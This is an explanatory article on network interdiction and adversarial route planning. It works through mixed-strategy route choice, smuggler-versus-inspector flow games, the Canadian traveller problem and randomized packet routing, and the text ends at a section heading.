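# Why the shortest path is not always the most secure route when an attacker can target it

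## Shortest routes, attackers and the order of moves

The shortest-path problem is to find the shortest route from one point of a network to another, measured in kilometres, minutes or money. Navigation apps solve it for drivers, and routing protocols solve it for internet traffic. Mathematicians represent the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). On a road map, the nodes are junctions and the edges are stretches of road. Each edge has a weight in the chosen unit, and the shortest path is the route whose edge weights have the smallest sum.

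The best-known method for finding the shortest path comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. The algorithm begins at the departure node and repeatedly picks the unvisited node closest to the start, checking whether going through that node gives its neighbours a shorter total distance than any found before. Once it picks the destination, no shorter route can exist, provided that no edge has a negative length. *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) assumes that "the length of each branch is given", a branch being an edge. This assumption suits a road map when conditions are stable, but it fails when somebody can see or guess which road a traveller will take and then make that road worse.

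Operations researchers call the study of that situation network interdiction. Interdicting an edge means blocking, damaging, watching or ambushing it, which makes it harder to use or puts the cargo at risk. For example, a police patrol on a mountain pass interdicts the pass for smugglers. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) studies the standard version, in which an attacker with a limited budget destroys or lengthens edges to make the shortest path from start to destination as long as possible. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) reviews later work. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) mentions uses ranging from drug enforcement to the control of infections in hospitals.

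Either player may be in the right. The route planner may be a smuggler and the attacker a customs service, or the planner may be an army supply officer and the attacker an enemy drone crew. Washburn (2014), in *Network Interdiction*, calls the players User and Breaker, while military writers prefer Blue and Red.

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) assigns each edge a normal travel cost, an added penalty if it is attacked, and an attack cost. The attacker may choose any set of edges whose total attack cost is within the budget. A route's total cost is the travel cost of all its edges plus the penalties for those attacked. For example, a bridge that takes three minutes to cross and has a penalty of 20 costs 23 if attacked and 3 otherwise. The penalty may represent lost time or the chance of losing the vehicle, and the modeller decides how many minutes of driving that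 loss is equivalent to.

### Falling rocks and a waiting pursuer

The shortest-path method still works when a route is dangerous but nobody is trying to harm the traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a river with three bridges. One is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten travellers on the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. The traveller should cross at the safe bridge. If that bridge is a day's hard hike upstream, the traveller has to weigh the hike against a 10% chance of death, but this is still a simple calculation because the chance of rocks falling does not depend on which bridge the traveller chooses.

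Now an armed pursuer waits on the far bank and can catch the traveller only by standing at the right bridge. The safe bridge becomes the obvious place to wait. If the traveller therefore chooses the bridge with the rocks, the pursuer can follow the same reasoning and wait there instead, and this holds for any other reason to prefer one bridge. Černý and colleagues make the same distinction for road networks, arguing that ordinary route planning copes with passive or random risks but may fall short against an opponent who adapts.

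### Two routes and one attack

A small example is enough to show what changes. Two roads lead from a depot to a town and share no stretch. The short road has length 10 and the long road length 14. The attacker can attack one road. An attack on the short road, which crosses an exposed bridge, adds a penalty of 20; an attack on the long road, where drivers can work their way around an obstruction, adds only 5. The planner's total cost in each case is:

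| | Attack on the short road | Attack on the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Planner takes the short road | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 |
| Planner takes the long road | 14 | 14 + 5 = 19 |

The planner wants a low number from this table and the attacker wants a high one. This is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player loses, the other gains. The planner's best choice depends on what each player knows when choosing.

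Suppose the attacker moves first and the planner sees the attack before departure. A pure strategy is one fixed plan that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, covers every occasion on which the player has to choose. The planner's best plan is to take the long road if the short one is under attack, and the short one otherwise. The planner's route then has a cost of 10 if the attacker targets the long road and 14 if the attacker targets the short road, so the attacker prefers to target the short road. The planner avoids the penalty of 20 by running the shortest-path calculation again with the new costs, and with this information never faces a cost above 14.

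Israeli and Wood's problem has this order of moves, and *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (Gutfraind, Hagberg and colleagues, 2010) likewise says that the attacker must go first in the classical formulation. The attacker's decision is trivial with two roads but hard on a large network. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) notes that the problem is NP-hard even if the attacker just picks a set number of edges to block. In practice, this means no known method solves every large case quickly.

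If the order is reversed, the planner commits to a road first, and the attacker finds out which one, perhaps from a timetable or an informer, before attacking. The planner is then certain to lose 30 on the short road or 19 on the long road, and should take the long road to lose 11 less. The planner doesn't need to randomize, because the long road has the smaller loss when attacked.

In the remaining case, both players choose without seeing the other's choice. Washburn treats this as a separate class of games, in which Breaker can keep his actions secret. No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the planner settles on the short road, the attacker will want to hit it. The planner will then want the long road, so the attacker will want to hit that one instead, which makes the short road attractive again at a cost of 10.

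The way out is a mixed strategy, in which a player picks among the choices with set probabilities. A driver who draws one of five cards each morning, with the short road on a single card, plays a mixed strategy that takes the short road with probability 0.2. To see why 0.2 is the right number, let p be the probability of the short road:

- If the attacker hits the short road, the planner pays on average 30p + 14(1 − p) = 14 + 16p.
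- If the attacker hits the long road, the planner pays on average 10p + 19(1 − p) = 19 − 9p.

Raising p makes the planner's average worse if the attacker targets the short road and better if the attacker targets the long one. The worse of the two averages is lowest when they are equal. Setting 14 + 16p = 19 − 9p gives p = 0.2, and both averages are then 17.2.

The attacker's calculation has the same form. If the attacker hits the short road with probability q, the planner's average cost is 10 + 20q on the short road and 14 + 5(1 − q) = 19 − 5q on the long road. The two costs are equal when 25q = 9, so q = 0.36, and both are again 17.2.

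The two mixtures form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. If the planner switches to a 50/50 split, the attacker's best response is to attack the short road, which raises the average cost to 22. If the attacker switches to a 50/50 split, the planner's best response is to take the long road every time, which lowers the average cost to 16.5. The expected cost when both play the equilibrium, 17.2, is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value.

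The average cost is 17.2, but individual trips cost between 10 and 30. In equilibrium the planner takes the long road and meets the attack on 51% of trips, at a cost of 19, and takes the long road unharmed on 29%, at a cost of 14. About 13% of trips cost 10, and the remaining 7% cost 30. A planner who could not tolerate a single trip costing 30 might reasonably prefer a certain cost of 19, but the calculation leaves out that preference because it assumes players are risk-neutral.

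### What the attacker may know

The planner can achieve 17.2 even if the attacker knows the method. Suppose the attacker learns that the driver draws from five cards, one of them for the short road. An attack on the short road yields 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 14 = 17.2, and an attack on the long road yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 19 = 17.2, so this knowledge doesn't help the attacker. Knowing which card the driver drew that morning would help a good deal, because the planner would be back to choosing between 30 on the short road and 19 on the long road.

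Bertsimas and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the attacker, in a model where a sender divides material among many routes and the attacker removes a fixed number of edges. The sender wants as much as possible to arrive, which leads to the maximum-flow methods used against smuggling. An attacker who chooses edges at random, with the best probabilities, limits the sender to exactly the same amount as an attacker who sees the shipment plan before choosing. The randomness helps because the sender doesn't know which edges will be removed. If the attacker instead fixes the choice and lets the sender see it, up to k + 1 times as much material can get through, where k is the number of edges removed, and some examples reach that limit.

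In the two-road example, the attacker gains 3.2 by concealing its move (from 14 to 17.2) and another 1.8 by spying on the planner (from 17.2 to 19). Each player does best when it can see the other's move before choosing its own.

Dijkstra's algorithm is still useful in the equilibrium calculation. If the planner knows how often the attacker strikes each edge, the expected cost of an edge is its travel cost plus its penalty times the probability of an attack there. Černý and colleagues point out that the planner's best response, meaning the best reply to a given strategy of the other side, is then the shortest path under these adjusted costs. Against an attacker who hits the short road half the time, the adjusted lengths are 20 for the short road and 16.5 for the long one, so the long road is the best response. Against the equilibrium attacker both roads come out at 17.2, so either is a best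 response, and the planner has a reason to keep to the 0.2 mixture only because the attacker can react. Methods for networks with thousands of roads, such as the double oracle, repeat this step many times.

Transport engineers arrived at the same game while studying a different problem. Bell (2003), in *The use of game theory to measure the vulnerability of stochastic networks*, gives every link a normal cost and a failed cost. A router looks for a low-cost path while an imaginary tester may make one link fail. In the two-road example the normal costs are 10 and 14 and the failed costs are 30 and 19. Bell wanted to find the links whose loss would harm a network most, and used the tester's equilibrium probabilities to measure this.

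### When the long road loses but still helps

In the example so far the long road is the better of the two fixed choices whenever the attacker can anticipate the planner. It is easy to conclude that security means taking the longer way round. One change to the numbers breaks that conclusion. Let an attack on the long road also cost 20:

| | Attack on the short road | Attack on the long road |
|---|---|---|
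| Planner takes the short road | 30 | 10 |
| Planner takes the long road | 14 | 34 |

Against an attacker who knows the planner's habit, a planner who always takes the short road loses 30, and one who always takes the long road loses 34. The long road is the worse fixed choice, yet the planner should use it half the time. With p again the probability of taking the short road, the average loss is 14 + 16p if the attacker targets the short road and 34 − 24p if the attacker targets the long one. These are equal when 40p = 20, so p = 0.5 and the planner loses 22 on average. If the attacker targets the short road with probability q, the planner's average loss is 10 + 20q on the short road and 34 − 20q on the long one. These are equal at q = 0.6, which gives the same 22.

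The shortest path can fail in two ways. Sometimes a longer route is better as a fixed choice, as 19 beats 30. In other cases, such as the equal-penalty game, no single longer route is better, but an unpredictable mixture of routes is. The shortest route is still part of that mixture and carries half the trips. Someone who tested the alternatives one at a time in that game would find nothing better than 30 and would keep driving the short road.

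| Who sees what | Penalties 20 and 5 | Penalties 20 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees the attack first | 14 | 14 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 17.2, short road on 20% of trips | 22, short road on 50% of trips |
| Attacker sees the route first | 19, always long | 30, always short |

### The size of the detour and the size of the penalty

Replacing the numbers with letters shows exactly where each kind of failure begins. Let the short road have length a and penalty P, and the long road length b and penalty Q. The detour adds a distance d = b − a.

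If P is no larger than d, the short road's effective length under attack, a + P, is no more than b, so the planner should always take the short road, even though the attacker will strike it every time. With a penalty of 3 on the short road, for instance, its effective length is at most 13, while the long road's is 14 even without an attack.

If P is larger than d, an attack on the short road makes the long road the better choice, and always going short stops being an equilibrium. Equating the averages as before gives three formulas:

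- The planner takes the short road with probability Q / (P + Q).
- The attacker hits the short road with probability (d + Q) / (P + Q).
- The value is a + P(d + Q) / (P + Q).

It is therefore worth leaving the shortest path at least some of the time when the penalty exceeds the detour. The condition is stricter for the long road to be the better choice against an attacker who sees the route. In that case b + Q must be less than a + P, so the gap between the two penalties, P − Q, must exceed the detour. In the example with penalties of 20 and 5, the gap is 15 and the detour is 4, so the long road is better. If the penalties are equal, the gap is zero and the short road is better, however small the detour.

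If the attacker cannot harm the long road at all, Q is zero, and so is the planner's probability of taking the short road. The planner then always takes the long road in the unseen game too, at a cost of b.

Oddly, the planner's mixture in these formulas depends only on the penalties. If the long road grows from 14 to 20, the planner still takes the short road one time in five, although the detour is now much longer. The attacker adjusts instead, hitting the short road with probability 0.6 rather than 0.36, and the value rises to 22. The planner sets its probabilities so that neither road is a better target, and the attacker's reward for choosing a road is that road's penalty times the chance that the planner is on it. For the same reason, the planner's mixture would not change if the attacker cared only about successful hits and not about the fuel the planner wastes.

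The rule also explains a surprising result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A fugitive with no pursuer should always take the safe bridge, but one with a pursuer should favour the most dangerous bridge, crossing the safe one with probability 36/121, the rocky one with 40/121 and the cobra bridge with 45/121. An ambush at the safe bridge takes away a certain escape, while one at the cobra bridge takes away only an 80% chance of escape. The safe bridge therefore has the largest penalty, so the fugitive uses it least. The fugitive survives with probability 72/121, about 60%, compared with two in three if the pursuer were the only danger.

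### What else has to hold

A penalty larger than the detour is not enough by itself, because the attacker must also be able to predict the route. The attacker might learn it from a spy or from the traveler's habits. Černý and colleagues warn that repeated use makes a fixed route an easy target, even if the planner took the attacker into account when choosing it. In *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information*, the basic evader takes the shortest path still open in every period, and the attacker learns by watching. The attacker may not even need to watch, since anyone who has the same map and guesses that the planner relies on Dijkstra's algorithm can run it to find the route.

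An attacker who cannot predict the planner's route is much less of a threat. If the attacker in the equal-penalty game chooses which road to strike by tossing a coin, the average cost is 20 on the short road and 24 on the long road, so the planner should always take the short road. Gutfraind and colleagues model an evader who moves at random with a bias towards the least-cost path. This randomness can represent the attacker's incomplete knowledge of who is coming and how.

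For mixing routes to help, the attacker must also be unable to attack every road at once. If the attacker has two attacks, one for each road, the costs in the equal-penalty game are 30 and 34 on every trip, so the planner should always take the short road. With penalties of 20 and 5, the costs are 30 and 19, and the planner should always take the long road. When every road is attacked, the game becomes a shortest-path problem with higher costs.

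Finally, the alternatives must avoid the attacked edge. If both roads begin with the same bridge, and an attack there adds 20 to the trip, the attacker can hit it and bring the totals to 30 and 34, so the detour doesn't help. A shared edge does less harm when it is the lesser danger. Suppose an attack on the shared bridge adds only 5, an attack on another stretch of the short road adds 20, and the long road has no other weak point. The planner should then take the short road a quarter of the time, for an expected total of 18, compared with 30 for always taking the short road and 19 for always taking the long one.

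### Where the shortest path remains the best choice

Reversing three of these conditions gives three cases in which a planner can safely ignore the attacker when choosing a road. In the first, the penalty is smaller than the detour. In the second, the attacker can hit every road and does about the same harm on each. In the third, every route shares an edge, and the attacker can do no greater harm anywhere else. The extreme case is a network with only one path, such as the single line of edges that Černý and colleagues use in their proof that equilibria are hard to compute in general. The planner there has nothing to decide, and the whole difficulty lies in the attacker's choice of which edges to hit within the budget. A planner in that position will gain more from spending money to guard an edge or build an alternative to it than from studying how to choose routes.

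The shortest path also remains best when danger increases evenly with distance and no attacker directs it. If every kilometre adds 0.1 units of expected loss, roads of 10 and 14 km score 11 and 15.4 when length and loss are added together, so the shorter road still ranks first. If every kilometre carries a 1% chance of losing the vehicle, the vehicle gets through with probability 0.90 on the short road and 0.87 on the long one. A detour therefore makes the trip less safe as well as longer.

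A danger that nobody aims, like the rocks on the bridge, can make a longer road the better choice if it is greater on some roads than others. The planner should then take that road every time rather than choosing at random. Treating such a danger as an enemy is a mistake. Suppose only the short road has a landslide risk, a one-in-ten chance of adding 20. The short road then averages 12 and the long road 14, so the planner should always take the short road. A planner who uses the mixture from the first game, taking the short road one trip in five, averages 13.6. Bell (2000), in *A game theory approach to measuring the performance reliability of transport networks*, pits a traveller against an "evil entity" that picks the state of the roads. Bell acknowledges that the equilibrium describes travellers who are extremely pessimistic about the network, and offers it as a basis for cautious design.

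## Smugglers and inspectors on a road and river network

The planner on the two roads weighed four units of extra distance against the risk of attack. A drug smuggler fears arrest far more than a longer drive, so a model of smuggling can ignore distance. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995) does this in a model motivated by US and allied efforts to intercept drugs, and the chemicals used to make them, on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean.

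Operations researchers had worked on interdiction since the 1950s, and the war in Vietnam gave them a reason to study how to cut a guerrilla army's supply lines. Machado and Sinotti (2004) recount this history in *Conflito em Redes* and mention a 1991 study by Steinrauf on seizing precursor chemicals on the roads and rivers around the Mamoré, on the border between Brazil and Bolivia. Most models before 1995 did not include chance. Washburn and Wood included it both in whether a checkpoint detects a passing smuggler and in how the two players choose.

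In this game, the smuggler picks a path between two nodes while an inspector sets up a checkpoint on one edge, and neither sees the other's choice. The smuggler gets through unless the path includes that edge, in which case the inspector detects the smuggler with a known probability p, which differs from edge to edge. The smuggler tries to minimize the overall probability of detection, and the inspector tries to maximize it. In terms of the two-road game, every travel cost is zero and the penalty on an edge is its p.

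In a small example network, a direct road joins the start to the destination, with p = 0.8, and a river route has two legs, with p = 0.5 on the first and 0.4 on the second. If the smuggler always takes the road and the inspector knows it, the inspector waits there and catches 80% of the trips. If the smuggler always takes the river, the inspector waits on the first leg and catches 50%. The river is the best fixed route, but a smuggler who chooses randomly between the two routes can reduce the share caught to 31%.

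### Why the game is a flow problem

The smuggler's strategy is the share of trips sent along each route, with the shares adding up to 1. If a share f of all trips crosses a particular edge, an inspector who always stands on that edge catches the smuggler on a share p × f of trips. The best strategy makes v, the largest value of p × f on any edge, as small as possible.

Dividing everything by v changes the condition on each edge to f/v ≤ 1/p, and the scaled shares add up to 1/v instead of 1. Making v small is the same as making 1/v large, so the smuggler's problem is now to send as much as possible from start to destination without putting more than 1/p on any edge. This is the maximum-flow problem, which engineers also solve to find how much water a network of pipes can carry. Each edge has a capacity of 1/p, so an edge with a good checkpoint acts as a narrow pipe. An edge where the inspector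 can detect nothing has effectively unlimited capacity.

If the maximum flow is F, the value of the game is 1/F, and each route's share of the trips is its share of the flow. In the example, the capacities are 1/0.8 = 1.25 for the road, 1/0.5 = 2 for the first river leg and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the second. The first leg limits the river route to 2, so the maximum flow is 1.25 + 2 = 3.25 and the value is 1/3.25, or about 0.31. The smuggler takes the road on 1.25/3.25 of the trips, or about 38%, and the river on about 62%.

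The inspector's strategy uses a cut, a set of edges that separates the start from the destination, so that every route crosses at least one of them. Ford and Fulkerson proved in the 1950s that the maximum flow F equals the total capacity of the minimum cut, the cut with the least capacity. The inspector visits each edge of the minimum cut with probability (1/p)/F. These probabilities add up to 1 because the capacities in the cut add up to F. Crossing any of these edges carries a risk of p × (1/p)/F = 1/F. Every route crosses at least one, so the inspector catches the smuggler with probability at least 1/F. The smuggler's mixture keeps this probability at or below 1/F, so neither player can improve.

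The minimum cut in the example is the road and the first river leg. The inspector spends 38% of the time on the road and 62% on the first leg, and never visits the second. The first leg gets more time because an inspection there is less likely to detect a smuggler, so the inspector has to be there more often to make the river as risky as the road.

This shortcut matters because the number of routes grows much faster than the network. A street grid of 20 by 20 blocks has 840 stretches of street, but about 138 billion routes between opposite corners even if the traveller never doubles back. A maximum-flow algorithm doesn't need to list them. Ford and Fulkerson's method repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and fills it, rerouting earlier flow where this makes room for more.

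If every checkpoint detects every smuggler, all the capacities are 1, and the maximum flow is the largest number of routes that share no edge. If there are five such routes, the smuggler picks each one a fifth of the time and the inspector catches one trip in five. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) describes this version for data packets on a computer network.

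### Bad routes that help and checkpoints that don't

If the example had a second road, with a barrier where the inspector detects everyone (p = 1), that road would be the worst fixed route on the map. But its capacity of 1 would raise the maximum flow to 4.25 and lower the value from 0.31 to 0.24, and the smuggler should use it on 24% of trips. The inspector would have a third place to watch and would have to watch the other two less often. Any extra route that shares no edge with the others helps a smuggler with a single possible destination.

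Better equipment helps the inspector only on some parts of the network. Raising the detection probability on the second river leg from 0.4 to 0.5 changes nothing, because the first leg already limits the river flow to 2. Raising it on the first leg from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the maximum flow to 2.5, and the inspector then succeeds on 40% of trips. Making detection certain on the road instead cuts the maximum flow only to 3, and the inspector succeeds on 33% of trips.

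### More inspectors and more starting points

With more than one inspector, the flow calculation is still simple if detection is certain. For example, if there are five routes that share no edge, two inspectors catch two trips in five. The calculation needs more care when detection is imperfect, because two inspectors can be on the same route, where the second adds nothing on the trips that the first stops.

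Suppose two inspectors stand on different edges and detect smugglers independently. If both are on the river, a smuggler who takes it gets past them with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The inspectors should put one person on the road and one on the first river leg 70% of the time, and both on the river the other 30%. The smuggler should take the road on 20% of trips, and the inspectors then catch the smuggler on 56% of trips. With three inspectors, one on every edge, the detection risk is 80% on the road and 70% on the river, so the smuggler should always take the river.

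| Inspectors | Detection on the best fixed route, if known | Detection with the best mixture | Trips by road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 70% | 56% | 20% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 0% |

As on the two roads, choosing between routes at random no longer helps the smuggler once every edge is under attack, and finding the safest route becomes a shortest-path problem. If each edge has length −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of being caught there, the shortest route has the best chance of passing every checkpoint, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds it.

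Washburn and Wood also solved versions with several smugglers and with unknown origins and destinations. Letting a smuggler choose among starting points requires only a change to the map. *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions* (Dahan and Amin, 2015) describes this change for a related game, adding an artificial start node and joining it to every real starting point by a free edge of unlimited capacity. The smuggler then chooses a starting point as part of the route.

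This trick fails if the smuggler has to use each starting point a set share of the time. A police force might estimate these shares from what each region produces. Suppose two separate routes start in different regions, with p = 1 on one and p = 1/3 on the other. The capacities are 1 and 3, so a smuggler who can choose freely takes the first route a quarter of the time and faces a 25% risk. If half the supply has to come from each region, an inspector who always watches the first route catches half of it. To handle such quotas, Machado and Sinotti guess an upper bound on the total flow, give each starting point a capacity equal to its quota of that bound, and compute the maximum flow. They then use the result as the new bound and repeat until it stops falling. In preliminary tests, the method performed well on a network with about 58,000 routes.

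### What an interdictor gains from chance

The smuggler in this game makes one trip, but a trafficking organisation may divide a large cargo among many routes, and an interdictor may close several edges outright. In this setting, Bertsimas and colleagues found that k closures chosen at random can stop up to k + 1 times as much cargo as a fixed plan that the sender sees.

Suppose 100 jungle tracks, each able to carry one tonne, lead to a river port, where five ferries, each able to carry all 100 tonnes, cross to the far bank. Four patrols can each close one track or one ferry. If the sender can see which ones are closed, closing four ferries stops nothing, because the whole cargo can go on the fifth. The patrols do best by closing four tracks, and 96 tonnes arrive. If the patrols instead close four ferries at random each day, and the sender has to divide the cargo among the ferries beforehand,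 each ferry runs one day in five on average. However the sender divides the cargo, an average of 20 tonnes arrive. The sender therefore delivers 4.8 times as much when the closures are visible, and this ratio approaches its limit of 5 as the number of tracks grows.

The gain depends on the sender committing early. If the drivers can wait on the bank until they see which ferry is running, all 100 tonnes cross.

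Finding the best random plan is easy when the interdictor can close only one edge. With several closures it is harder, and the difficulty depends on what the sender can adjust. If the sender fixes only how much each edge may carry, and can steer the surviving cargo within those amounts, the calculation stays manageable for any fixed number of closures. If the sender fixes complete routes, the difficulty is much less clear. Bertsimas and colleagues stated that this version is NP-hard from two closures upwards, relying on an earlier proof by Du and Chandrasekaran. In *The Complexity of Computing a Robust Flow*, Disser and Matuschke (2017) found a flaw in that proof and gave a new one for the case where the number of closures can grow with the network. This reopened the question for any fixed number of closures from two upwards, which *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized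 Network Interdiction* (2025) also addresses. An approximate answer is easier to get. For two closures, a linear program (an optimisation with only straight-line formulas) from Bertsimas and colleagues comes within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum.

These problems are hard partly because the number of attacked edges is limited. In *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games*, Dahan, Amin and Jaillet (2018) remove the limit and instead charge the interdictor for each edge inspected and the sender for transport. They compute an equilibrium in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the network. Because the sender pays for transport, distance matters again, and a minimum cut no longer describes the interdictor's inspections, which may cover several edges on the same route.

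### A traveller who sees the attack

In all these games, the smuggler commits to a route without knowing where the inspector is. In Israeli and Wood's shortest-path network interdiction model, the traveller sees the attack and then re-plans.

Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, sets out the standard formulation. Write c for an edge's length, d for the delay that an attack adds, r for the cost of attacking it and B for the attacker's budget. The attacker sets x to 1 for each edge under attack and to 0 for the others. The problem has two levels:

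- The traveller chooses the route with the smallest sum of c + d·x over its edges.
- The attacker chooses x to make that smallest sum as large as possible, subject to the sum of r·x being at most B.

Solving one level inside the other is awkward, but the two can be merged. Each node gets a number π, with π = 0 at the start, and for every edge from i to j, π at j must be at most π at i plus the edge's current length, c + d·x. Adding up these conditions along any route shows that π at the destination can't exceed the length of that route, so its largest possible value is the length of the shortest path. The attacker can now choose x and the π values together to maximise π at the destination.

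The merged problem is still NP-hard, because each edge is either under attack or not. The problem is much easier if the attacker can spread delay over the edges in any amounts, and Fulkerson and Harding solved that version in 1977 with a maximum-flow method. Yeh applied the merged form to a variant in which the attacker can also block nodes. A free solver found provably optimal attacks for all 18 smaller grids, 17 of them in under ten seconds. On larger grids, up to 15 by 30 nodes, it found good attacks but could not prove them optimal in the time allowed.

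An attacker who picks the most damaging closures one at a time can miss the best plan. Suppose three crossings of 5, 7 and 7 km lead from a depot to a crossroads, and two roads of 5 and 6 km lead from the crossroads to a town. A separate 20 km road runs directly from the depot to the town. The shortest route is 10 km. With one closure, the attacker does best to close the 5 km crossing, which raises the shortest route to 12 km. With two closures, the attacker does best to close both roads from the crossroads to the town, which forces the traveller onto the 20 km road. Any pair of closures that includes the 5 km crossing leaves a route of 13 km or less.

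### A traveller who sees the attack but guesses the costs

A smuggling ring that has just moved into a border region may hear about every new checkpoint but have only a rough idea of how dangerous the roads are without them. *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, August 2026) studies this case. The evader sees the attack and knows the delays, but has to estimate the ordinary cost of each edge with a machine-learning model trained on past data. The interdictor knows both the true costs and the estimates. The formulation has the same two levels as before, except that the evader minimises the estimated cost while the interdictor maximises the true cost of the evader's route.

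Without an attack, a planner choosing between two roads only needs to rank them correctly, but with one it also needs to know how much their lengths differ. Suppose the planner correctly estimates the shorter road in the earlier example at 10, but puts the other at 35 instead of 14. It still takes the shorter road, which is the right choice until an attack adds 20 to that road. The attacked road now has an effective length of 30, so the planner should switch to the road of length 14. Because it compares 30 with 35, it stays on the attacked road, and its route is effectively 16 longer than necessary.

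Decision-focused training, a popular way to train such models, has this weakness. It penalises only the extra cost of badly chosen routes, so it stops correcting the model once the model chooses the right routes, even if the estimated cost differences between routes are wrong. Prediction-focused training instead tries to make every cost estimate accurate. Hartmann and Naghizadeh propose also training on attacked networks, with attacks either drawn at random or chosen to do the most harm.

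The tests used a grid of 25 nodes with 70 possible routes, where the interdictor could attack 5 of the 40 edges. Each method was judged by how much higher the evader's cost was than if it had known the true costs. When costs were hard to predict, decision-focused training did better than prediction-focused training without attacks, but about 13 percentage points worse with them. Under attack, training on random attacks made the decision-focused method about 3 points better than the prediction-focused one, and training on worst-case attacks made it about 6 points better.

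The results on a road network of Anaheim, California, with 416 nodes and 914 edges, are less consistent. In the easier of two settings, prediction-focused training beat every other method once the interdictor attacked, including both versions of the remedy. In the harder setting, every decision-focused method beat prediction-focused training by 100 points or more, and worst-case training did best. The costs were artificial, and each setting had only five runs. The remedy looks useful when costs are too complicated for the model to learn well, but the Anaheim results are a reason to keep prediction-focused training, the simpler method, in other cases.

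### Blockages found on the way

A traveller may also know every distance on the map but discover that an edge is blocked only on reaching one end of it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced this case in 1991 as the Canadian traveller problem, named after drivers who set out in winter without knowing which roads snow has closed. Researchers usually judge a strategy by comparing the distance travelled with the length of the shortest open route, which someone with full information would have taken.

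Suppose at most k edges are blocked, all roads run both ways, and at least one route stays open. The traveller can set out on the shortest route on the map, return to the start on meeting a blockage, cross the blocked edge off the map and try again. Let L be the length of the shortest open route. That route always stays on the map, so every route the traveller tries is at most L long. Each of the at most k failed attempts adds at most 2L, there and back, and the successful attempt adds at most L, so the total is at most (2k + 1)L. The traveller therefore goes at most three times as far as necessary with one blocked edge, and at most seven times as far with three.

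No fixed rule can guarantee that the traveller goes less than 2k + 1 times as far as necessary. Suppose k + 1 separate roads of equal length lead to the destination, and each can be blocked only at its far end. An opponent who knows the rule blocks the first k roads the traveller will try, so the traveller drives all of them there and back before finding the open one. If the traveller instead tries the roads in random order, and the opponent has to block them beforehand, the traveller meets k/2 blocked roads on average and goes k + 1 times as far as necessary. Westphal proved in 2008 that no random rule can guarantee a better average ratio on every map.

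The bad case arises only on roads with no way off them, because a traveller who meets a blockage near the end of such a road has to drive back to the start. Suppose the short road from depot to town runs 10 km without a turning and ends at a bridge. Another road reaches a different bridge after 9 km and the town after 12 km, and a lane from the near side of that bridge also leads to the town in 5 km. At most one of the two bridges is closed. If the bridge on the short road is closed, a traveller who took that road drives 10 km out, 10 km back and 12 km by the other road, or 32 km in total. A closed bridge on the other road adds only 2 km, for a total of 14 km.

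Whether the short road is worth the risk depends on how often the bridges close and on who closes them. If weather closes each bridge on a share r of days, never both at once, the short road averages 10 + 22r km and the other road 12 + 2r km, so the short road is shorter on average when r is below one in ten. If an opponent closes one bridge on every trip without seeing which road the traveller takes, then in equilibrium the traveller takes the short road on only one trip in twelve and averages about 13.7 km.

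## Internet packets sent over several paths at random

A smuggler who makes one trip is either caught or not, but an attacker can intercept part of a file sent over the internet, because the connection splits it into many small packets. Routers normally send all of a connection's packets along the same path, so an attacker who taps a cable on that path usually sees them all. If each packet took its own route, the attacker might see only some of them.

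### Why a single path is easy to tap

The nodes of this graph are routers, and the edges are the cables or radio links between them. Each router keeps a table of which neighbour to pass a packet to next for every destination. Routing protocols fill in these tables with shortest paths, often counting each edge as one hop. The entries stay the same until the network changes, so anyone who knows the layout can work out the path.

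In *Game Theoretic Stochastic Routing for Fault Tolerance and Security in Computer Networks*, Bohacek, Hespanha and colleagues describe two attacks that are possible when all packets follow the same path. An attacker who taps one link on the path can reconstruct an unencrypted file. An attacker who breaks into one router on the path can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, posing as each party to the other while they agree on an encryption key.

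The network may not react to such an attack. Routers check on each other by exchanging short greeting messages, and a compromised router can keep answering these while it intercepts a single victim's packets. The other routers then keep the same route, so when the victim's computer resends the missing packets, they go through the compromised router again. A compromised router can also draw in extra traffic by advertising falsely low routing costs, which the next section covers.

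Having several equally short paths gives only limited protection against a targeted attack. Many networks divide traffic among such paths using equal-cost multipath routing (ECMP). The router chooses a path by a fixed calculation on the connection's addresses and port numbers, so all the packets of one connection take the same path.

Hespanha and Bohacek proposed an alternative in *Preliminary Results in Routing Games* (2001), which they and their colleagues later called stochastic routing. Each router stores a probability for each neighbour and uses these probabilities to choose every packet's next hop at random. Each packet is sent only once, but together the packets cover many paths. If an edge fails, the packets on other paths still arrive while the routers recalculate. Sending a copy of each packet along every path would be even more reliable, but an attacker could then capture every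 packet by tapping any one path.

The probabilities come from a zero-sum game between the routers and an attacker. The game has two versions, which differ in what the attacker can do.

### An attacker who picks one edge in advance

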